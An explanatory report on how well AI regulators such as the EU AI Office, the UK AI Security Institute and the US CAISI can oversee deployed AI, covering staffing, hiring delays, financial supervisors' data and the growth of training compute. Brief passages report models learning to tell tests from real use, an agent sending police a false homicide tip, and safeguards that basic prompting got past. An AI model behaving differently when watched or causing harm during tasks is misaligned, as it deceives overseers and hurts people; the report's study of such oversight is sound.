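# Regulators' technical capacity to oversee deployed AI, and the growth of training compute

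## What does overseeing AI require, and why does training compute matter to it?

Public bodies oversee artificial intelligence by finding out which AI is in use, testing it, catching the harm it causes and making companies fix it. Governments have long done the same for medicines, banks and aircraft, but they started late with AI. Britain set up the first state body for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the EU passed its AI Act, the first broad law on the subject, in 2024. Many of the authorities that now deal with AI in their daily work, such as banking supervisors and equality bodies, hired their staff for other work.

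Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Laws in the EU and California place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Training compute has also grown very quickly, and people who doubt that regulators can cope often point to that growth.

### Models, systems and how developers make them

Training produces a model, a large network of numbers, known as weights, that turns an input into an output. A system is the product people use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT as its example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests, so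 the same model can be safe enough in one product but not in another.

The distinction between a model and the systems built on it determines what an authority should examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, in training and passes them on to every system built on it, while no single application reveals them. An authority that examines only a bank's chatbot will therefore miss them. Testing the bare model is not enough either, because it won't show what the model can do once a company gives it passwords and permission to act. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* noted in August 2026 that any British law making testing compulsory would have to settle whether the test covers the base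 model or an agent, meaning a model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps.

The AI Act calls an AI model "general-purpose" if it can do many different tasks and go into many products. Developers make such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The software judges results against people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, against the correct answer.

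After release, a model uses compute each time it responds to a user, a process called inference. Newer "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute during inference and do better on hard problems as a result. Developers also keep adjusting their models after release, so the version a regulator tested in spring may differ from the one people are using by autumn.

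### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing AI involves four tasks: knowing which systems exist, examining them, noticing harm after release, and compelling changes. These tasks require different people and powers, and a regulator can be good at one but unable to do another.

To know which systems exist, an authority needs facts about them, such as who made each one, what it does, who uses it and how much compute went into it, more than it needs access to the models themselves. A modest staff with a database can keep track of these facts, provided a few of them know enough to spot an implausible entry. A legal duty on companies to supply the facts is scarcer, and it matters because the companies most worth knowing about may be the least willing to volunteer them. Systems that a developer uses only in-house are the hardest to track, and Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know particularly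 little about them.

Examining AI models requires expensive specialists. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as Britain's AI testing body was then called, described using automated question sets, attempts by specialists to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much more a model helps an attacker than a web search would, and tests of agents. These methods need machine-learning engineers, experts in biology or computer intrusion, and enough computing power to run a model repeatedly. Some tests were quick. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting got past language models' safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

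Agents take more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, explained in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but an examiner who does not follow every step the agent took can miss a serious mistake along the way. The examiner therefore needs logs as well as answers. The examiner also needs either a legal right to demand the model or a developer willing to lend it. Even then, the results may mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence than it used to be.

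Harm after release shows up in complaints, hospital or bank records, and companies' own logs. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and it is hard to think of a laboratory test that would have caught this. An authority needs a way to receive reports, software to sort them, analysts who can tell a fault in the model from a user's mistake, and a law that requires companies to report. Rule-makers often omit such provisions. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued, 27 include no means of detecting a breach.

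Compelling a company to change a model takes lawyers, investigators with access to company documents, and a statute that allows an order or a fine. It also takes engineers and the means to rerun tests, because a regulator that orders a repair has to be able to tell whether it worked. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to judge whether a system is transparent. The regulator then has formal authority, but nobody can check its effect.

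Britain lacks the legal basis for most of this. The gaps listed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, include statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a pending cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

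### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator can issue binding orders. A testing institute can measure a model and pass on what it found, and there its powers end.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the market. It can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models but is "not a regulator", as it said in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. By November 2026 it had a new official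 name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that lists its duties. Sector regulators each oversee a single field, such as banking, medicines, transport or equality, and deal with AI when the firms they supervise start to use it.

Much of the oversight of AI falls to sector regulators. Four in five of the governing bodies in Schwab and colleagues' survey have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the banks it licenses to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This gives it strong control over the banks but very little over the developers of the models. The institutes can examine the models, but of the eleven jurisdictions that have a body for evaluating AI, Schwab and colleagues found that only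 the EU's can act on its findings.

Voluntary access can also end for reasons outside an institute's control. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). According to news reports in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. The following month, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

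An institute without powers can still have influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and that AISI also lacks direct powers. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI, and none found by CAISI, in their published documentation for models released in 2026. Developers seem to listen to good testers even when the law doesn't require it, at least while it suits them.

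Regulators need expertise as well as legal power. *Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026) argues that enforcement of the AI Act depends on skilled staff in both the national authorities and the AI Office, and adds that Brussels and the member states are competing for the same scarce people. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading AI laws, scores an oversight body's mandate, legal authority and resources separately.

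### Counting operations

Developers and lawmakers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A machine that performed 10^18 operations every second would need about 116 days to perform 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP in this sense is a total. Chip makers also quote operations per second, which is a speed and has a confusingly similar abbreviation.

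People describe the growth of compute either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time, and converting one into the other takes one line. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is g^t times what it was. Set g^t equal to 2, solve for t, and multiply by 12 to get months:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 5 times a year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. For growth of 4 times a year, it is 6 months. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. Over five years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, while growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by about 3,100.

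### The pacing problem

Numbers like these add to an older worry, known as the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits the idea to Lyria Bennett Moses, writing in 2007, and to Gary Marchant and colleagues. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents the results of the Pacing Project at Arizona State University. It covers nanotechnology, genetics and robotics as much as computing.

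Marchant's own chapter argues that computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially for decades, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower. For example, Congress tied the requirements of an American clean-air law to a particular ozone standard, even though the same law told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically, so any update would make the requirements absurd. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume explains why such a gap matters with an argument about technical capacity. He argues that courts and agencies apply principles to facts, and that they apply them badly when they misunderstand the facts.

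Waiting until the facts are in also has a drawback. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change once the effects are clear, because it has become entrenched. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in the physical economy, attributes institutions' delays to limits on how fast they can observe, interpret and respond.

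The claim is being widely repeated again. Satariano and Kang made it in September 2026 in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, citing delays to the AI Act. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), duties on one large group of high-risk systems, including AI for hiring and credit decisions, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties on another group now start in August 2028. But legislators chose to postpone those duties, so the delays are weak evidence about what regulators could have managed.

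*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) dissents, arguing that well-designed general law rarely needs to change for a new technology, and that rules tailored to one technology tend to leave the law less adaptable and less coherent. This argument has some force as a point about rules, since contract law has absorbed many inventions. It does less to resolve the problem of regulators' capacity, because even when a court can apply the ordinary law of negligence to a chatbot, somebody still has to find out what the chatbot did and why.

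A regulator's workload depends on how many models and systems there are, how often developers change them, how hard each is to examine and how many incidents follow. Some of these probably rise with compute, but they need not rise at the same rate, so a regulator does not have to grow as fast as compute. A model trained with five times the compute of its predecessor is still one model to register and one provider to contact. Examinations could take fewer hours with better tools, or more if the systems are agents that work through thousands of steps.

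A more reasonable test of keeping pace is whether an authority can still do its tasks in time to matter, such as learning of a model before millions of people use it or finishing an examination before the next version replaces the model. An authority whose staff doubles every two years might pass this test even if compute doubles every five months, but a large staff might not be enough if the authority has no right to see the model.

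Training compute does affect a regulator's workload, because it determines which models the law covers. It is useful for this because officials can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. AISI used it similarly in 2024, when it could not evaluate every release and chose models partly by their training compute. The growth of training compute can therefore be used to predict how many models the law will cover. If the threshold stays fixed, a developer whose largest model used one hundredth of that amount, and whose training compute grows fivefold each year, will reach the threshold in a little under three years. So will every rival on the same path. Forecasts of a regulator's caseload start from this calculation, so a regulator that misjudges the growth rate will also misjudge how many people to hire.

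## How many experts do AI oversight bodies have, and how fast can they hire?

The EU's AI Office had 145 employees in six teams at the end of July 2026, days before it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Of these, 34 worked in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, the two teams that enforce the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) attributes these figures to a Commission official. The UK's AISI, which cannot issue fines, had about 250 people a year earlier. CAISI, in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has a budget of $10 million a year.

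### How the AI Office grew

In May 2024 the European Commission planned for its AI Office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. By December the Office had about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, used these figures to argue that the Office was badly understaffed. He complained that the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 people for the Act but seemed to have spread its staff over other work, such as international coordination.

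The Office had more than 125 staff by about September 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought it to at least 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In spring 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told Parliament that it had more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. So the Office took about two years to reach the size announced in 2024. In July 2026, seven months after its deadline for hiring the extra 35, it was still about 15 people short.

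The formula for doubling times works for people as well as for compute. From December 2024 to August 2026, a span of 20 months, the staff grew from 85 to 145:

doubling time = 20 × ln 2 / ln (145/85) = 20 × 0.693 / 0.534 ≈ 26 months

This is growth of about 38 per cent a year. The table gives the same calculation for shorter periods and other groups of staff. Its last row starts with Voss's estimate that AISI had over 150 people in December 2024 and ends with the roughly 250 that, according to Transformer, AISI reported in August 2025.

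| Staff | Period | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, everyone | December 2024 to August 2026 | 85 | 145 | 26 months |
| AI Office, everyone | December 2024 to September 2025 | 85 | 125 | 16 months |
| AI Office, everyone | September 2025 to August 2026 | 125 | 145 | 51 months |
| AI Office, people enforcing the AI Act | December 2024 to August 2026 | 30 | 72 | 16 months |
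| AISI, everyone | December 2024 to August 2025 | 150 | 250 | 11 months |

Most of the starting figures are round numbers or minimums, so the results could be off by several months, and the 51 months by more. Still, the Office clearly grew quickly until autumn 2025 and slowly afterwards. An organisation filling a fixed number of posts tends to grow this way, so the 26-month average is a poor basis for a forecast. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in 2027. If it gets them all and fills every post by the end of that year, the Office will have 183 staff, and its doubling time from August 2026 will be about four years.

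The enforcement staff seem to have grown faster than the Office as a whole, although Voss may have counted people by their work and the Commission by their team. Headcounts also don't distinguish between lawyers, biologists and press officers. Staff growth over the 26 months doesn't show whether the Office is keeping up with AI, because nobody has shown how many people it takes to supervise each company or model.

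### How many people examine the most capable models

Press reports from the summer of 2026 put the team that handles the most capable models, known inside the Commission as unit A3, at 36 to 38 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gave 37, and the official who spoke to Soares gave 38. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety and compliance teams had 71 people between them, which leaves 37 after subtracting the 34 in compliance. All four are counts of the same team made within a few days of each other, and differences of one or two people are expected as staff come and go.

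Virkkunen's figure in the spring was higher, at over 40. Some people may have left by July. According to tportal, one person who left was Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor and joined the Commission in early 2025. Virkkunen may also have counted people whom the officials left out in July, such as staff on loan from elsewhere. In September, Satariano and Kang reported that the safety unit had about 40 people, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so the team's size probably did not change much over the year.

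The figure of 35 comes from Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a group that has pressed the Commission to use its new powers early. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is close to the size of either team but only half of the two together, and the Commission said in 2024 that the compliance team would contribute to investigations and impose sanctions. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, then gave 35 as the number of people overseeing the most powerful models, which is more accurate. About 37 people examine the most capable models, and a little over 70 across both teams enforce the Act.

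tportal names five companies that the 37-person unit will supervise: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. It also lists four dangers that the Commission has singled out, namely help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The unit therefore has fewer than two people for each of the 20 combinations of company and danger, even before accounting for leave and legal work. Virkkunen says most of the staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suggests that the unit has fewer specialists in the other three dangers.

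### Advisers, new posts and new duties

The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who serve for two years and advise both the Office and the national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They have experience in fields such as advanced AI, engineering and technical auditing. They advise on subjects including how to evaluate models and which models to class as posing a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the panel can formally alert the Office to such a risk and that the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

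The panel is bigger than the safety unit, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its members are advisers and do not replace officials who follow one company's models week to week.

The same announcement named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a senior role guiding its testing of models. Abate has worked on verification, the use of mathematical methods to establish that a system behaves as its designers intended. Applications for the post had closed in December 2024, more than a year and a half before the announcement.

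The Commission has advertised contract posts in the compliance and safety units and expects about 40 places to open there during 2027, according to Politis. This roughly matches the 38 additional employees that Soares reports, who still need approval in the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 go to the two units, the enforcement staff will rise from about 72 to about 110.

Some of the new staff will take on new duties. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave the Office oversight of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to a Council of the EU document on the proposal, the Office would also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under supervision, from 2028. In November 2025 the Office planned to hire 53 people for this oversight and the sandbox,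 according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). If the 38 posts are what remains of that plan, the Office will get fewer people than it thought it needed for the new duties alone, and none to help the staff who already examine models.

### The call for 160 people

Pour Demain, a policy organisation that follows the AI Act, has recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, its report found that the planned staff and budget looked inadequate for enforcement. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

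The case for a larger staff is based on the work the law creates. Christoph would like the Office to start by asking every company that signed its voluntary code of practice to show how it is keeping its commitments. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed. Staff would have to read the answers and identify what is missing. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests and have to supply more detail. Evaluating a model takes even longer, and Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to do it, so the Office cannot rely on contracting them when it lacks the expertise itself.

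Christoph also compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The smaller, less experienced AI Office is therefore unlikely to be quicker.

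The figure of 160 doesn't follow exactly from this evidence. Like the other estimates, it is best read as a judgment about scale by people who want strong enforcement. Voss had asked for over 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025, a target that seems to come from Virkkunen's promise of 200 people for the Digital Services Act. Dagens PS suggests that the Office will probably need more than 150.

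The difficulty of reaching 160 people by the end of 2030 depends on who counts toward the target. If it includes everyone in the two enforcement units, the Office starts with 72 people and would have to double that number roughly every 45 months, a slower pace than it has managed so far. With 40 more people in 2027, it would need only about 50 over the following three years. If the target includes only people who examine the most capable models, the Office starts with 38 and would have to double that number about every 25 months, hiring entirely from the scarcest part of the labour market.

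Touzet's answer to the shortage is to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems sensible for a team of 37, but Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that an office that spends all its effort on hacking and loss of control will neglect the other risks in the law and end up choosing its cases based on headlines. A larger staff would reduce this trade-off.

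### AISI's head start

AISI began in 2023 with £100 million, or about $135 million. The comparable sum for the AI Office was €46.5 million, or about $55 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that Transformer cites. By August 2025 AISI employed about 250 people, of whom about 90 were technical staff. AISI's technical staff are a better comparison than its total staff for the AI Office's safety unit, which had about 40 people the following spring. By that comparison, AISI had a little over twice as many people to examine models, about the same as the ratio between the two bodies' total staffs in late summer 2025.

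Both AISI figures are now more than a year old. A November 2026 Associated Press report, carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, puts CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million a year.

Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI, who became an adviser to the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, attributes its growth to the way the government set it up, free of much of the usual bureaucracy and able to work like the "great startups within government". He has an obvious interest in that explanation. By Voss's figure and AISI's own, the staff grew by two-thirds in eight months.

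AISI achieved this without a law to enforce. Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer it was hard to understand why the AI Office, which does have a law to enforce, was so much less ambitious. This may be partly because AISI's staff can work on research and testing, while the AI Office's staff must divide their time among well over 100 responsibilities, by Transformer's count.

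### CAISI's small budget and lost independence

The Associated Press calls CAISI tiny but gives no headcount, so its budget is the best guide to its size. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If one specialist costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, a modest guess for this field, that would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

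Members of both parties want to raise CAISI's funding. A bill that would establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount but withdrew it, explaining that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more money, and said it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He would like experts to serve limited "tours of duty" and then go back.

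CAISI published the results of its model tests until June 2026, when officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while the government implemented a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal's account, which appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described a struggle over who should control testing. Some officials thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Because the sources are unnamed, the motive is uncertain, but it is well established that CAISI stopped publishing. Congress was asking about it by August, and the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had still not resumed.

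In May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security tests before releasing them, but the announcement disappeared from its website within a week, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials ordered the removal, according to the Journal's sources, although CAISI kept testing models internally.

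CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days. The next director left after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. By November staff were reporting there informally.

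Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence, and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Either way, small regulators elsewhere have already lost free access to CAISI's assessments of models, and now have to test a model themselves or go without an assessment.

### National authorities in the EU

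The AI Office enforces only part of the AI Act. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and each member state had to name its own by 2 August 2025. A year after that deadline, the European Commission said in an announcement that effective enforcement still depended on states "ensuring that national competent authorities are properly designated and adequately resourced". The Commission did not say how many states had done so, but it probably would not have raised the point if all 27 had.

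Besides naming an authority, a member state must pass a law that gives it powers. *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, an open letter from epicenter.works to Virkkunen and heads of government, warned that too few states had done so. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that paid better, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. He also expected that governments under financial pressure might put AI investment ahead of regulation. More staff would not solve another problem he raised, which is that even richer governments might hesitate to act against companies in which they were investing.

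The EU funds a project in which UNESCO and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure help train national supervisors. In UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute proposes different first steps for authorities at different stages. The newest would start a library of past cases and choose someone to lead on oversight, which suggests that some may not yet have such a person. Those with more capacity would set up a monitoring unit, and only the most advanced would watch AI systems in real time.

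### Why hiring is slow

People who follow the AI Office blame its slow growth on pay, procedure, nationality rules and the loss of staff to other employers. AISI faced the same competition from AI companies but grew quickly, so comparing the two helps test each explanation. The comparison is rough because AISI differed from the Office in several ways at once.

Job advertisements at the AI Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily make more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants. AISI has paid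 more than the civil service normally does, which must have helped it recruit. No civil service salary comes close to what a leading laboratory pays, but AISI still hired from DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI Office also hired Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Evidently some experts will take a large pay cut for this work. Low pay reduces the number who will, but it probably explains only part of the difference between the two bodies.

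The recruitment procedure looks like a stronger explanation. Hiring at the Commission takes several months, and Uuk knew of candidates who took other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took far longer to fill. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli ran it as well as the whole AI Office. In January 2026 the Commission gave the job to Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. He may well be good at it, since running an enforcement unit is largely administrative work, but his appointment does not suggest that many specialists were trying to join. AISI's chair stresses its freedom from ordinary procedure as its advantage, which fits the timing, because AISI grew fastest while the AI Office's top posts were empty.

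Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told tportal that the Commission also needs to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. The posts it is now advertising are contract positions, which may put off people who have permanent jobs.

All AI Office staff must be EU citizens. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which Baneth thinks is a political wish rather than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, argues that the pool of European AI experts is very small because many have moved to the United States for the money or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. AISI tells applicants that it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it is based in London. Nationality limits could therefore help explain why the two bodies differ in hiring, though their effect is hard to separate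 from London's appeal. Security clearance could also shrink the pool, especially for work on weapons or hacking, but none of the people Transformer interviewed mentioned it.

Departures are the hardest cause to measure. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved the other way. Two people are few in an office of 125, but losing them would matter to a safety unit of about 40, if that is where they worked. These moves show that European public bodies recruit partly from one another, which doesn't increase the total number of experts they employ. AISI must also lose people to the laboratories, but it seems to have hired faster than they left, so departures look more like something that worsens slow hiring than a separate cause. CAISI's case is different, because the White House removed a director who had already left the laboratories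 for government, and better pay or faster hiring would not have prevented that.

Critics talk less about the number of posts, although it may matter as much as anything else. AISI had £100 million before it had any staff. CAISI's budget stayed flat for three years, so it could not have grown much even with plenty of applicants. The AI Office has faced both hiring and budget constraints. It missed its 2025 target even though it had posts to fill, and it will not know how many people it may hire for 2027 until the EU budget is settled.

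## What can authorities see of AI that is already in use?

Many authorities don't know where companies are using AI, so extra staff are of little use to them. The clearest figures come from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 120 that answered whether they collected data on how the financial industry uses AI, 24 per cent did, 34 per cent planned to start within two years, and 43 per cent had no plan to.

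### What financial supervisors collect

The researchers also asked about particular risks. The table shows percentages of the authorities that answered, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much firms use AI, and for what | 24 | 34 | 43 |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18 | 37 | 45 |
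| Model risk and data quality | 16 | 41 | 43 |
| Cyber risks and defences | 13 | 43 | 44 |
| Indirect signs of AI use | 12 | 28 | 59 |
| Fraud and disinformation using AI | 9 | 42 | 50 |
| Discrimination and bias | 5 | 36 | 59 |
| Market correlations caused by AI | 5 | 37 | 57 |

Half of the regulators ranked bias among the top five risks of AI in finance, yet only six authorities collected data on it. Of the firms asked, 65 per cent said they did not check their own models for bias, so authorities that want to start collecting data would get no results from those firms.

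If many banks rely on the same AI model, they may all try to sell the same assets at the same moment. A supervisor could not foresee this from any one bank's records and would need comparable data from many firms, including which supplier each one uses. The danger is plausible, since 76 per cent of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models.

Supervisors lack comparable data on AI. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, found that its members were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. In its survey, members said they had no agreed definition of AI and struggled to compare countries. Without a definition, one bank may count the statistical model that has scored its loans for 20 years while another counts only chatbots. The Board also warned that dependence on suppliers,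 market correlations, cyber risks and weak control of models were particularly hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). It blamed limited data and a lack of transparency, which supervisors cannot fix just by hiring more staff.

A second survey, for the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, asked 148 financial supervisors about their own abilities. (SupTech, short for supervisory technology, is the software that supervisors use in their work.) Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report that 56 per cent had limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovations and 54 per cent lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models. Digital Transformation Solutions, one of the organisations behind both the survey and the article, runs a government technology platform, so it probably gains if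 supervisors decide they need more of this technology.

Both surveys rely on officials' accounts of their own organisations. These accounts are good enough for factual questions, such as whether an authority collects data, although an authority that once sent banks a questionnaire and one that receives figures every month could both truthfully answer yes. They are less reliable for judgments such as "limited capacity". A supervisor that has tried to examine a bank's model may rate its own capacity lower than one that has never tried, because it has learned how hard the work is.

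The Cambridge survey's results also depend on who answered. Participation was voluntary, and the researchers warn that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. If that is true of regulators, the real share that collects data is below 24 per cent. Only two of the 130 authorities were in North America, and 61 per cent were in emerging and developing economies. Each authority counts once, however many banks it oversees. The survey is therefore decent evidence about the typical financial regulator, but it doesn't measure how much of the world's banking a regulator is monitoring for AI risks.

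### Using AI and supervising it

In the Cambridge survey, 40 per cent of financial firms had reached the two most advanced stages of using AI, compared with 20 per cent of regulators. Much of the press coverage was about this gap. The figures are shares at one point in time, so they don't support the common claim that firms are adopting AI at twice the rate of their supervisors.

The size of the gap also depends on which kinds of AI are counted. The Cambridge figures cover AI of every kind, including older statistical methods, and show a smaller gap. Fernández and colleagues looked only at generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found that 30 per cent of financial institutions had deployed it fully, while 2 per cent of supervisors were using it in a sustained way, a ratio of 15 to 1.

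Neither ratio is a good measure of supervision. Fernández and colleagues argue that supervisors who are slow to adopt AI will be less able to assess the models that banks use and to spot fast-moving risks. This is partly right, since people who have built a model know where models tend to fail. But most financial firms use AI to automate paperwork, write software and answer customers, and a supervisor doesn't need to do any of these things at the same scale to check them. Using a chatbot to summarise documents teaches an examiner little about a bank's credit model. A supervisor that uses no AI can still order the bank to explain how it tested that model, provided someone on the supervisor's staff can understand the answer.

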